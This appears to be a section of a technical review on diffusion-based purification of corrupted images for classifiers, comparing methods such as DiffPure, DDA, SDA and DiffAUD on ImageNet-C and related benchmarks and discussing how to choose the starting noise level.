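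Their guess explains why the fog stays, but not why DiffPure does so badly on it. If the model only left the fog in place, accuracy should fall by about a fifth, as it does on brightened images, but it falls by more than nine-tenths. The rest of the drop comes from lost contrast. Fog at severity 5 cuts the image's contrast to about a quarter, so its power drops sixteenfold and the signal-to-noise ratio in the middle frequency band falls from 3.7 to 0.23. The model probably produces a believable foggy scene with the wrong objects in it.

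Gao and colleagues also blame the guidance for some failures, because it ties the output to a damaged input. The failures they published include frost, fog and changes in brightness. The guidance can't be the main cause of these, because DiffPure has no guidance and does worse on all three.

Snow and frost combine fine and coarse damage. Flakes and crystals have small, sharp parts that added noise can hide, but both corruptions also whiten large areas. DDA gains 2.6 points on snow, which is near the smallest difference detectable with 500 images, and 6.8 points (34 images) on frost, its largest gain among the four weather corruptions. The frosted salamander that became a "spider web" after DDA amplified the frost pattern is therefore a real failure but not a typical result.

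The gains on weather corruptions depend on averaging in the prediction for the original image. Without this averaging, Yu and colleagues measured 22.7% accuracy for DDA on weather, compared with 28.5% for the untreated images. On blur, the denoised images alone scored slightly higher than the untreated ones (14.1% against 13.0%).

### Corruptions outside the standard list

Developers of a defence inevitably learn which corruptions are in ImageNet-C, so results on other corruptions are a useful check. ImageNet-C-bar contains ten more types, chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Gao and colleagues ran DDA on it at severity 5 with unchanged settings.

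| Classifier | No defence (%) | DiffPure (%) | DDA (%) | DDA's gain (points) | DDA's gain on ImageNet-C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.8 | 19.8 | 29.4 | +3.6 | +11.0 |
| Swin-T | 44.2 | 28.5 | 43.8 | −0.4 | +6.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.2 | 32.1 | 46.3 | −0.9 | +4.9 |

The gain for ResNet-50 shrinks by two-thirds, and the stronger classifiers gain nothing. DiffPure's losses grow, with the largest, 15.7 points, on Swin-T. The mix of corruptions is a likely reason. Several of the new types, such as plasma noise and Perlin noise, are smooth, cloudy patterns that spread across many pixels, despite their names. Others lay sine waves or a checkerboard over the picture. Few resemble noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, which accounts for three of ImageNet-C's 15 types and most of DDA's gain there. DDA is therefore likely to help far more than the benchmark average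 on images with mainly sensor noise, and less on images with other problems.

Training a diffusion model on damaged images changes this result considerably. In *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation*, Oh et al. (2024) started with a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. They damaged ImageNet training photographs with standard augmentations, including one that mixes a photograph with intricate, unrelated pictures, and trained the model to recover the clean versions under a single fixed instruction, "Clean the image". The model, called Decorruptor, receives the damaged image as an extra input throughout the reverse process, so it has to learn which parts to keep.

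With ResNet-50, Decorruptor scored 41.8% on ImageNet-C-bar and a distilled version scored 47.1%, against 29.4% for DDA. On ImageNet-C, the two versions scored 30.5% and 32.8%, against 29.7% for DDA. The gain is probably much larger on ImageNet-C-bar because the model was trained to remove overlaid patterns from photographs, which is good preparation for that benchmark even though the exact test corruptions were unseen, as Oh and colleagues say. The approach also loses one advantage of the original defence, which needs no examples of corrupted images.

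ImageNet-W tests a more everyday corruption by adding a watermark to ImageNet's validation images. Many classifiers have learned to treat a watermark as evidence for a particular class. DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy on this set from 47.4% to 58.3%, and the pictures that Gao and colleagues show look free of the mark. Heavy noise hides thin strokes of lettering, and a thumbnail blurs them away. The remaining gap to ResNet-50's 76.6% on clean images may come mostly from the denoising itself, since the classifier scores about 58% on clean photographs after DDA. That comparison is loose, because one of the two figures after DDA may include averaging with the original image and the other doesn't.

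Changes of artistic style differ even more from ordinary damage. Tsai and colleagues tested DDA, with its usual 50 steps, on two sets of such images. On photographs whose textures a program had replaced with those of paintings, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 19.2%, but Swin-T's fell from 27.3% to 18.8% and ConvNeXt-T's from 35.3% to 27.8%. On hand-drawn sketches, accuracy changed by two points or less. DDA keeps coarse shapes and regenerates fine detail, so in principle it should handle repainted textures well. The losses suggest that the new textures are coarse enough to pass through the thumbnail, or that the diffusion model's replacements mislead good classifiers more than the painted textures did.

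### Changes of colour

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, looked for damage that purification does to images a classifier would otherwise get right. They recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of 20 other pictures and compared purifiers on the results. DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers, ScoreOpt and MimicDiffusion, lost about twice as much accuracy on the recoloured images as MAEP, Chen and Lu's own non-diffusion purifier. MAEP learns from pairs of images to turn an attacked picture directly into its clean original.

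Chen and Lu attribute the difference to training. Developers usually train classifiers on pictures with randomly altered colours, so that the classifiers rely less on colour. They rarely do this for diffusion models, because the models would then generate unnatural colours. A recoloured photograph therefore resembles the classifier's training data but not the purifier's, and the purifier moves it towards the nearest pictures in its own training set.

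It is less clear how this changes the answer, since the overall colour of an image easily survives noise at DiffPure's level. The model may keep the colour and alter the detail to fit it, so that greenish fur could come back looking like moss. That would make the classifier less accurate even if the colour cast alone did not.

They also tested the colour-related corruptions of ImageNet-C, and the diffusion purifiers were again more sensitive, especially ScoreOpt. But the images had been both corrupted and attacked, so the scores reflect both kinds of damage. Chen and Lu left DDA out of this test because it has almost no resistance to attacks (1.4% accuracy under attack on ImageNet).

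MAEP's smaller losses partly reflect how little it changes an image. On clean ImageNet photographs, its output had a PSNR of 34.8 dB relative to the input, compared with 25.5 dB for both DiffPure and DDA. A purifier that changes so little will preserve unusual colours, but will probably preserve fog too. The results are good evidence that diffusion purifiers damage some pictures unnecessarily, but they do not indicate whether MAEP would repair corrupted ones.

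### Damage that is not additive

DiffPure treats a damaged image as the clean image plus an added perturbation d, y = x + d. Chen and Lu write the general case as y = A·x + n, where A is an operation on the image, such as blurring, and n is added noise. The additive assumption holds when A leaves the image unchanged. A blur mixes pixels together, an opaque sticker replaces them, and a geometric distortion moves them, so the damaged image no longer contains the clean image intact.

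One can still describe any corruption as additive by defining d as the difference between the clean and corrupted images, but *NAPPure* points out that d may then be very large. A large d may be consistent with clean images from several classes, so a purifier can choose the wrong one, whereas a small d leaves few candidates. Occlusion is a clear example, because a sticker hides everything beneath it. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, images with missing regions likewise needed much more noise than blurred images before they looked like ordinary noisy photographs.

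The size of a corruption's pattern is a better guide to the ImageNet-C results than additivity alone. DDA does well on pixelation, elastic distortion and impulse noise, which aren't additive, but fails on fog, which adds to the image. Non-additive damage is most troublesome when it also extends beyond fine detail.

*NAPPure* replaces the additive assumption with an explicit formula for the damage, y = f(x, ε), in which ε stands for unknown settings. For blur, ε is the small grid of weights that mixes neighbouring pixels. For occlusion, it is the pattern, position and size of a patch, and for distortion, a map of how far each pixel moved. The method looks for the clean image and the settings together by minimising

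‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁·φ(ε) + λ₂·‖y − f(x, ε)‖²

where n is Gaussian noise and D is the diffusion model's denoiser. Each term penalises a different way of going wrong:

- The first is small when the denoiser returns x almost unchanged, which indicates a natural-looking image.
- The second, φ(ε), grows with the strength of the assumed damage, so that the method doesn't explain a clean picture as a heavily damaged one.
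- The third is small when applying the assumed damage to x reproduces the actual input.

The search begins with x equal to the input and with settings that represent no damage. It then adjusts the image and the settings in turn, usually for 500 rounds. It has no starting timestep or reverse process. The noise level σ varies at random between 0.4 and 0.6 and is used only to test whether the current image looks natural.

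All the tests use adversarial corruptions, in which an attacker chooses the blur weights, patch pattern or pixel shifts that most confuse the classifier. The main tests use 32×32 images of traffic signs and of the CIFAR-10 classes, and an additional test uses ImageNet photographs, with 512 images from each set. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Damage | Traffic signs, DiffPure (%) | Traffic signs, NAPPure (%) | CIFAR-10, DiffPure (%) | CIFAR-10, NAPPure (%) | ImageNet, DiffPure (%) | ImageNet, NAPPure (%) |
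|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.5 | 86.9 | 59.4 | 66.4 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Patch | 46.3 | 74.2 | 69.7 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 48.0 |
| Distortion | 21.9 | 51.4 | 23.1 | 48.2 | 7.8 | 21.5 |
| Additive | 60.7 | 83.2 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 46.9 | 60.2 |

Modelling the damage helps most with distortion, where accuracy more than doubles on all three sets. The gains on blur and patches are large for traffic signs, which have simple shapes and clear edges, and much smaller on the other two sets. On ImageNet, the gain on blur is 0.7 points, or about three images. A 15×15 blur probably destroys too much of a large photograph for any estimate of the blur to restore it, which fits DDA's failure on the blurs in ImageNet-C.

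These scores also depend on the defender knowing which kind of damage to expect. A version that allows for all four kinds at once averaged 59.3% on traffic signs, compared with 73.9% for the informed version and 47.6% for DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 59.7%, only 2 points above DiffPure. The developers also chose λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each kind of damage, using attacked images from a validation set. Poor values cut accuracy on distorted traffic signs from 57% to 4%.

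Running more rounds doesn't always improve accuracy. On traffic signs with patches, accuracy rose from 72.3% after 200 rounds to 74.2% after 500, then fell to 60.7% after 1,000, probably because the method had begun to overfit its estimate of the damage.

Ordinary corruptions may be easier to remove than these attacks, because nobody has optimised them against the classifier. Fog and low contrast also follow simple formulas, so the same search could in principle estimate a layer of cloud or a contrast factor along with the picture. *NAPPure* doesn't include a version for either.

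## Can the starting noise level be set for each image?

A fixed starting level adds the same amount of noise to clean and badly corrupted images. For Gaussian noise of known strength, the level can be calculated exactly for each image. For other kinds of corruption, researchers have proposed ways to estimate the level, but have tested them almost entirely on adversarial attacks or image restoration.

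### Gaussian noise of known strength

A photograph with Gaussian noise on it is already close to what a diffusion model trains on. The only difference is contrast, because the forward process fades the picture as it adds noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ (with pixels from −1 to 1), the procedure is:

1. Find the timestep t\* at which (1−ᾱ)/ᾱ = σ².
2. Multiply the noisy image by √ᾱ.
3. Denoise from t\*, without adding any noise first.

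Carlini and colleagues use this matching rule in denoised smoothing, a defence against adversarial attacks. The defence adds the noise, so σ is known exactly. It makes many noisy copies of the input, denoises and classifies each one, and returns the most common label, or abstains if the lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. If a share p of noisy copies would get the winning label, no perturbation shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. This guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary corruptions, which can be much larger. The longest perturbation in the ImageNet tests has length 3 (with pixels from 0 to 1), while fog that brightens a 224×224 image by only 10 grey levels is a perturbation of length 15.

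The accuracy figures still show how much of a picture matched denoising can recover. With a classifier that scores 88.6% on clean ImageNet photographs, denoised smoothing scored 82.8% at σ = 0.5, 77.1% at σ = 1.0 and 60.0% at σ = 2.0. (The paper scales pixels from 0 to 1, so its σ values are half these.) Accuracy would be somewhat lower on a photograph from a noisy sensor, because it contains a single draw of noise, while smoothing takes a majority vote over many.

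### Matching the noise in ImageNet-C

The table takes the strengths of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise from YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, and converts them to the scale used here. It also gives the matching step on the linear schedule. The last two columns show what happens if the defence adds noise up to step 150 anyway. The timestep given to the network then implies noise of 0.52, so the final column assumes that the network identifies the noise pattern but removes only that much.

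| Severity | Standard deviation, pixels 0 to 1 | σ, pixels −1 to 1 | Matching step | Total noise after noising to step 150 | Noise left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 71 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 150 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 209 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The mismatch is negligible at severities 1 and 2, but at severity 5 the leftover noise is slightly stronger than all the noise in a severity 3 image. DiffPure does worse than this calculation suggests. ResNet-50 scores 23.6% on noisy images at severity 3 with no defence, but only 5.0% on Gaussian noise at severity 5 after DiffPure, probably because the diffusion network builds on the excess noise.

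Starting from step 500, as DDA does, nearly removes the mismatch, but in the band model medium-scale detail then keeps 8% of its strength, compared with 63% when denoising starts from step 209. If a higher start is necessary for some other reason, the defence should add only the noise needed to reach that level. For step 500, the added noise is √(3.42² − 0.76²) = 3.33.

An experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows how much a mismatch can reduce accuracy. They trained separate denoisers on CIFAR-10, some on a single noise level and one on the full range, and measured an unchanged classifier's accuracy on the denoised images, where guessing would score 10%.

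| Noise in training | Accuracy at σ = 0.5 (%) | Accuracy at σ = 1.0 (%) | Accuracy at σ = 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| σ = 1.0 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| σ = 2.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| Full range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A denoiser set for twice or half the actual noise does little better than guessing. A full diffusion model with the wrong timestep may fail less badly, because its training included the image's actual noise level. Too little noise for the chosen timestep is easier to fix than too much, because the defence can add noise but can't remove it without denoising.

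Matching the starting step to the noise doesn't determine how to denoise from there. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* warns that errors build up over many steps, which favours the one-step estimate. But when Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler that takes 18 steps and adds no fresh noise, it beat the one-step estimate at every noise level. At σ = 2.0, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.8% to 53.8% for a WideResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for a vision transformer. So the fresh noise in the usual reverse process seems to cause much of the harm, more than the number of steps does.

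### Why the match is only approximate

The ImageNet-C code clips pixel values to the allowed range after adding noise, and *ConwayNet* (2026), which uses the same formula in its own robustness tests, then rounds them to 8 bits. The rounding has a negligible effect, but at severity 5 the clipping changes about 19% of the values in a mid-grey area and half of those in a black one. By calculation, this reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.76 to about 0.63 in the mid-grey area and 0.44 in the black one, which would match steps 180 and 130 instead of 209. Clipping also brightens black areas by about 39 grey levels on average because it removes the negative noise, and no choice of timestep corrects that.

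Shot noise poses a related problem. Its variance is proportional to brightness, so at severity 5 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8 in a mid-grey pixel and about 0.26 in a nearly black one (5% brightness). A single timestep for the whole image will be too high for some areas and too low for others.

The matching step also depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues give a closed-form formula for the cosine schedule, where a noise level of 0.76 matches step 409. For any other schedule, a simple numerical search works because the noise always rises with the step t.

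Some models need a further correction. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, denoise with a super-resolution diffusion model. Such a model normally takes a noisy large image and an enlarged, noised copy of a small one, each with its own timestep. Choi and colleagues have no small image, so they use the same noisy photograph for both inputs. They set the first timestep, t, by the matching rule and the second to k·t, with k above 1. The second input contains more fine detail than an enlarged small image would, and the higher timestep makes the model rely less on that detail. They call this crucial for good denoising. They tested adversarial robustness, so their results don't show whether the same k would suit images with common corruptions.

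### Estimating noise of unknown strength

A user rarely knows how noisy a photograph is, but Gaussian noise is fairly easy to measure because photographs have little power in the finest frequency band, so most of what appears there is noise. In the band model, estimating σ directly from that band gives 0.77 at severity 5, where the true value is 0.76. At severity 1 it gives 0.19 instead of 0.16, because the picture's own texture is no longer negligible compared with the noise.

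Yoon and colleagues estimate the noise from the denoising network. The network's score points from a noisy image towards cleaner ones, and shrinks as the image gets cleaner. They move the image a tiny distance δ along the score s(x), to x′, and measure how much the score has changed:

σ̂ = δ·‖s(x)‖² / (‖s(x)‖² − s(x′)·s(x))

A score that shrinks quickly indicates a small σ̂. The method sets each denoising step to 5% of σ̂ and stops once the score's norm is small enough. The amount of noise added beforehand remains fixed. The comparison on CIFAR-10-C varied that added noise, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the step-size rule.

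There appear to be no published results on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C for methods that choose the starting noise level for each image, though a limited search of preprints could have missed some. Yu and colleagues used ImageNet-C but fixed all their settings in advance.

### Choosing the level from the score

The most direct proposal is from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They noticed that the best t\* differs between images. One CIFAR-10 dog came out of DiffPure as a "frog" from step 100 but as a "dog" from step 60. Their method, SSNI, uses the length of the score as a measure of how far an image is from clean ones, and works as follows:

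1. Compute the average score of the image over noise levels from 0 to step 20, and take its length, E. Averaging matters because a score from one noise level gave lower accuracy under attack.
2. Compare E with the mean length μ for 5,000 clean reference images.
3. Set the starting step to t(x) = (t\* + b)/(1 + exp(−(E − μ)/τ)), where t\* is DiffPure's usual setting, b is a small allowance for going beyond it, and τ controls how sharply the level changes.
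4. Add noise up to step t(x), then denoise and classify as usual.

An image with a typical clean score gets a starting noise level of (t\* + b)/2, and one with a very abnormal score gets nearly t\* + b. Sun and colleagues added SSNI to DiffPure and to the method of *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, which runs several cycles of noising and denoising at rising levels (on CIFAR-10, four cycles from step 30, two from step 50 and two from step 125). The attacks limit the change to each pixel value, and each test set has 512 images.

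| Data and method | Clean, fixed level (%) | Clean, SSNI (%) | Under attack, fixed level (%) | Under attack, SSNI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.7 | 93.3 | 48.0 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, several cycles | 90.1 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.2 | 70.3 | 30.3 | 33.7 |
| ImageNet, several cycles | 70.2 | 72.7 | 42.5 | 43.5 |

SSNI consistently improves accuracy on clean images, which matters for common corruptions too because many inputs to a real system will be undamaged. On ImageNet, it recovers about 2 of the 8 points of clean accuracy that DiffPure loses. Its gains under attack are mostly within the variation between runs. It also raises DiffPure's time per image on ImageNet from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds, although Sun and colleagues call the extra computation lightweight.

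SSNI would need changes to handle strong sensor noise. Its starting step can't exceed t\* + b, so with t\* = 150 and a small b it can't reach step 209, which severity 5 requires. It also sets how much noise to add, while a noisy photograph needs a higher timestep and no added noise.

The score is a worse guide to other corruptions. In the band model, severity-5 Gaussian noise makes the fine band's score six to eight times longer than normal. Heavy blur, fog and low contrast remove fine detail, which shortens that score to less than two-thirds of its normal length. SSNI would therefore probably treat a foggy photograph as cleaner than a clean one and add less noise to it. Adding less noise might be better, given how badly DiffPure does on fog, but it would leave the fog in place.

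### Different levels for different regions

*Divide and Conquer* uses two noise levels within each image instead of one. It takes the activations of each block of the classifier, enlarges them to the size of the image, and marks the areas where any block responds strongly. On ImageNet, the marked areas get noise up to step 400 (σ ≈ 2.0) and the rest up to step 200 (σ ≈ 0.72).

A diffusion model is trained on images with the same noise level everywhere, so denoising has two stages. From step 400 to step 200, the model denoises only the marked areas, and at each step the method fills in the rest with the input, noised to the current level. (The published formula swaps the two areas, but the text is clear.) Below step 200 the noise is even, and the method uses the ordinary reverse process. With these stages alone, the marked areas matched their surroundings in texture but not in content, so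 at every step the method also adds ten steps' worth of noise and removes it in one go.

With noise varied by region, ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored 74.5% on clean images and 60.1% under attack. DiffPure, which applies noise evenly, scored 74.0% and 40.6% from step 200, and 61.7% and 41.7% from step 400. So the heavily noised regions brought most of the benefit of strong noise against attacks, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, the DiffPure figures are hard to reconcile with those of Nie and colleagues, who measured only 67.8% clean accuracy for the same classifier from step 150, which adds less noise. A sample of 512 images is unlikely to explain a 6-point difference.

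This division of the image suits attacks, which do most harm in the regions the classifier relies on. Common corruptions usually cover the whole image, so the lightly noised background would keep its fog or blur. On badly damaged images, the classifier may also rely on the wrong regions. A mask that covered only the damaged area, such as a watermark, would make more sense, but it would require a way to find that area.

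### Using several levels at once

If the right level is unknown, a defence can try several and combine the predictions. The vote in denoised smoothing uses one noise level for all copies, so it reduces the effect of unlucky noise draws but can't correct a bad choice of level. Sastry and colleagues average over one-step estimates from steps 50 to 450, but they use the same nine levels for every image, so most of the predictions come from levels that don't suit the image.

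### Damage with no equivalent noise level

Fog, blur and low contrast are difficult because their severity can't be expressed as an amount of Gaussian noise. *Adapt and Diffuse* (Fabian, Tinaz and Soltanolkotabi, 2023) gives the example of multiplying every pixel by a constant. The result may be very far from the original in pixel distance, yet dividing by the constant recovers the original perfectly. Faint random noise leaves the image close to the original but permanently destroys information.

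For example, the contrast corruption in ImageNet-C at severity 5 reduces each pixel's difference from the average to 5% of its original value, so a typical photograph with a pixel spread of 0.52 changes by about 0.49 per pixel. An estimator based on pixel distance would therefore choose σ ≈ 0.49, or about step 144. DiffPure used almost exactly this setting, and it made these images even harder for ResNet-50 to recognise.

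How much detail blur removes depends on the picture as well as the filter. Fabian and colleagues point out that the same blur does much more harm to a picture full of hair and texture than to a smooth one. Knowing the exact blur would therefore not be enough to determine the best starting level.

One way to match a corruption to a noise level is by appearance. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020) looked for the strength of Gaussian noise that scores the same as each ImageNet-C corruption on their measure of visual similarity. But this method needs the clean original for comparison, and images that look equally bad can need different treatment, such as removing grain or restoring contrast lost to fog.

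### Training a network to judge severity

Fabian and colleagues avoid the need for the missing equivalence by treating any kind of damage as noise. They work in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can expand it again. Their severity encoder uses a damaged image to produce an estimate ẑ of the clean image's compressed form and a prediction σ̂ of the error in that estimate. The training loss penalises errors in ẑ, errors in the predicted variance, and differences between the expanded image and the original.

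They assume that the error in ẑ behaves like independent Gaussian noise with the same strength in every number. If so, ẑ is a noisy version of the clean image with a known noise level, and a diffusion model trained on compressed images can start from the step with that noise level. The model therefore starts at a higher noise level for a badly damaged image than for an easy one. They report reconstructions up to ten times faster on average, with no loss of quality.

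Their aim is image restoration, so the gains don't show that a classifier would benefit. Like Decorruptor, the encoder has to train on pairs of clean and damaged images. For an unfamiliar corruption, both ẑ and σ̂ could be wrong. For example, an encoder trained only on blur and noise could be confidently wrong about a foggy photograph.

*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) applies a similar idea to images sent over a radio channel. A small network, trained on pairs of corrupted and clean signals, uses three statistics that the receiver can measure to estimate severity on a scale from 0 to 1. The method sets the starting step, within set limits, from a weighted combination of this severity and the channel's signal-to-noise ratio, and skips denoising when the step is zero. Skipping would be useful for common corruptions, where leaving an image alone is often better than denoising it. But the method relies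 on channel measurements, which someone with only a damaged photograph doesn't have.

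## Does it help to train the classifier on denoised images?

Choosing a better noise level changes only the image the classifier receives. Training the classifier on denoised images as well should recover some of the accuracy lost to the synthetic-domain gap.

### Fine-tuning on generated images

Guo and colleagues call their version Synthetic-Domain Alignment (SDA). They assume that the original training photographs are no longer available, as is often true for someone who downloads a finished classifier, so SDA generates its own labelled examples:

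1. Ask DiT, a diffusion model that draws a requested class, for 50 pictures of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
2. Noise each picture to t\* = 500 and denoise it in 50 steps, with the same diffusion model and guidance that DDA uses on test images.
3. Fine-tune the classifier on these 50,000 pictures for 15 epochs (passes through the set).
4. In use, give the denoised image to the fine-tuned classifier and the damaged original to the unchanged one, and add up the two sets of class probabilities.

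The classifier is trained without corrupted images. Fine-tuning raised Swin-B's accuracy on clean photographs denoised from DDA's starting noise level only from 61.6% to 67.6%, recovering a little over a quarter of the accuracy lost to denoising.

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, SDA beat DDA by 2.5 to 2.9 points with each of five classifiers. It also beat GDA by 0.3 to 2.2 points with the three classifiers that both papers tested. GDA's guidance and SDA's fine-tuning are separate changes, so a defence could use both, but Guo and colleagues didn't try combining them. The table averages their ConvNeXt-B results by corruption family.

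| Corruption family | No defence (%) | DDA (%) | SDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 47.8 | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| Blur | 31.3 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| Weather | 58.1 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Digital | 47.5 | 54.1 | 55.8 |

Nearly half of the gain over DDA is on blur, where denoising alone does little. With ResNet-50, the gain is 5 points on blur and zero on noise. Denoised images lack some of the fine texture of photographs, so a classifier trained on them may learn to rely less on texture, which would help with any image that has lost it.

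On weather corruptions, SDA recovers only about half of the accuracy that DDA loses, and ConvNeXt-B still does better on the untreated images. Fog is the worst case, where accuracy is 51.5% with no defence and 44.6% with SDA. SDA does worse than DDA only on contrast (45.4% against 48.1%). Training the classifier on denoised images doesn't help much when the diffusion model has left the fog in place or lost the object.

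Overall, SDA recovers about a sixth of the accuracy that ConvNeXt-B loses under severity-5 corruption, and about a quarter of what ResNet-50 loses.

### The same recipe on other tasks

Guo and colleagues repeated the procedure on other data and other kinds of model. One was DeepLabv3, a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. Its score was mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Another was LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, which had to pick the right ImageNet class from four options.

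| Test | Model | No defence | DDA | SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-W (watermarks), accuracy | ConvNeXt-B | 70.1 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | ResNet-18 | 45.4 | 65.3 | 72.4 |
| PASCAL VOC-C (segmentation), overlap score | DeepLabv3 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet-C with four options, accuracy | LLaVA 1.5-7b | 91.2 | 91.2 | 93.6 |

In segmentation, almost all the gain comes from denoising. The pattern is the reverse of that on ImageNet, with blurred images improving most. The score on defocus blur rises from 22.7 to 45.0 with DDA, while the score on Gaussian noise rises only from 9.8 to 16.6. This may be because the diffusion model was different (the text-to-image model FLUX schnell). The score on foggy images still fell, from 53.9 to 36.3 even with SDA.

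The LLaVA model behind the 91.2% baseline had already been fine-tuned on real photographs in the same question format. Without that step, LLaVA scored 83.5%, so training on the format added 7.7 points and adapting to denoised images added 2.4. DDA alone gained nothing on average, because gains on Gaussian noise (86.8% to 92.4%) and similar corruptions offset a loss on low contrast (89.5% to 75.8%).

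The 7.1-point gain over DDA on CIFAR-10-C is by far the largest, but alignment may not explain all of it. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 classifier with a learning rate a hundred times higher than the one they used for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that rate, fine-tuning on 50,000 new images could have retrained much of a small network.

### Training on known kinds of damage

SDA's training pictures were undamaged before they went through the diffusion model. DiffAUD, a 2024 method, starts from damaged ones. In *Diffusion-Based Adaptation for Classification of Unknown Degraded Images*, Daultani, Tanaka and colleagues degraded real photographs with Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur or JPEG compression at random strength. They then trained one classifier on the damaged photographs and another on the same photographs after DDA. At test time, DiffAUD adds the first classifier's scores for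 the original input to the second's scores for the denoised input.

Each classifier is also trained by distillation. Three teacher networks first specialise in one degradation each, and an extra loss term pulls the final classifier's internal features towards theirs. Distillation seems to make little difference, as a ResNet-50 trained on damaged images scored 47.3% on ImageNet-C with it and 47.2% without it.

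DiffAUD beat DDA by 5.0 to 5.5 points on ImageNet-C. Measuring how much of that gain comes from diffusion requires a comparison with the classifier that trained on damaged images and reads the input directly, with no denoising. The table covers all five severities, so its scores are higher than those at severity 5. In the last row, each image has blur, noise and compression applied one after another, as might happen inside a camera.

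| Test | Classifier | Clean training (%) | Training on damage, no diffusion (%) | DDA (%) | DiffAUD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 39.5 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 52.1 |
| ImageNet-C | Swin-T | 53.6 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet-C | ConvNeXt-T | 57.5 | 61.3 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 87.1 | 81.6 | 87.7 |
| Three kinds in sequence | ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 50.6 | 57.5 | 65.0 |

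Training on three kinds of damage beats DDA on ImageNet-C with all three classifiers, without using a diffusion model. Of the 12.6 points that DiffAUD adds to an ordinary ResNet-50, 7.8 come from this training. Diffusion accounts for at most the other 4.8, since DiffAUD also combines two different networks, which usually helps on its own. Daultani and colleagues don't report results for two damage-trained classifiers combined without denoising, which would separate the two effects. On CIFAR-10-C, diffusion adds about half a point.

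The gain from training is also narrower than the average suggests. For ResNet-50, three-quarters of it comes from five corruptions: the three types of noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression. The training set includes Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, and the other three closely resemble corruptions in it. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier handles unfamiliar corruptions, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions.

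Adding diffusion to damage-specific training mostly helps with different corruptions than the training does. ResNet-50 gains 17.5 points on glass blur, 11.9 on impulse noise and about 8 each on elastic distortion and pixelation, but loses 4.0 on fog and 2.9 on contrast. Damage-specific training and denoising therefore complement each other to some extent.

The sequential test is the best evidence for combining them, with the diffusion step adding 14.4 points for ResNet-50 and 7.3 for ConvNeXt-T. The published columns for weak, medium and strong damage appear to be in the wrong order, since accuracy is highest under "strong", but this doesn't affect the averages. In the column with the lowest scores, the ResNet-50 trained on damaged images reached 26.5%, DDA 45.3% and DiffAUD 57.4%. A classifier trained on blur, noise and compression separately evidently performs poorly on all three at once,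 and the diffusion model removes enough of the mixture to help.

DiffAUD also tested the synthetic-domain gap separately by comparing two classifiers on denoised CIFAR-10-C images only. The one trained on denoised images scored 75.4%, and the ordinary one scored 74.6%. Neither exceeded 81% on any corruption, even brightness, where the ordinary classifier scores 93.9% on the untreated images. At DDA's settings, then, most of the accuracy loss on these tiny images seems to come from content that denoising removed. That is hard to reconcile with SDA's large gain on the same benchmark, unless much of that gain came from SDA's heavier retraining.

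### Training on one-step estimates

DiffAug, the training method of Sastry and colleagues, needs neither generated pictures nor simulated damage. For each training photograph, it picks a timestep at random from the whole schedule, adds the matching noise and computes the one-step estimate x̂_t. The classifier learns from the ordinary photograph and the estimate together, both with the original label y, so the training loss gains an extra term:

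−log p(y | x̂_t)

DiffAug adds one run of the diffusion network per training image. Sastry and colleagues used it to train ResNet-50 from scratch and to fine-tune classifiers that already used other robustness methods, such as AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each photograph. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 before and after adding DiffAug. "One-step average" is their method of averaging predictions on the original image and nine one-step estimates.

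| Classifier | Untreated images (%) | DDA, denoised image only (%) | One-step average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.9 → 20.9 | 28.4 → 31.2 | 27.1 → 32.2 |
| AugMix (ResNet-50) | 26.7 → 29.5 | 33.2 → 34.6 | 34.1 → 38.6 |
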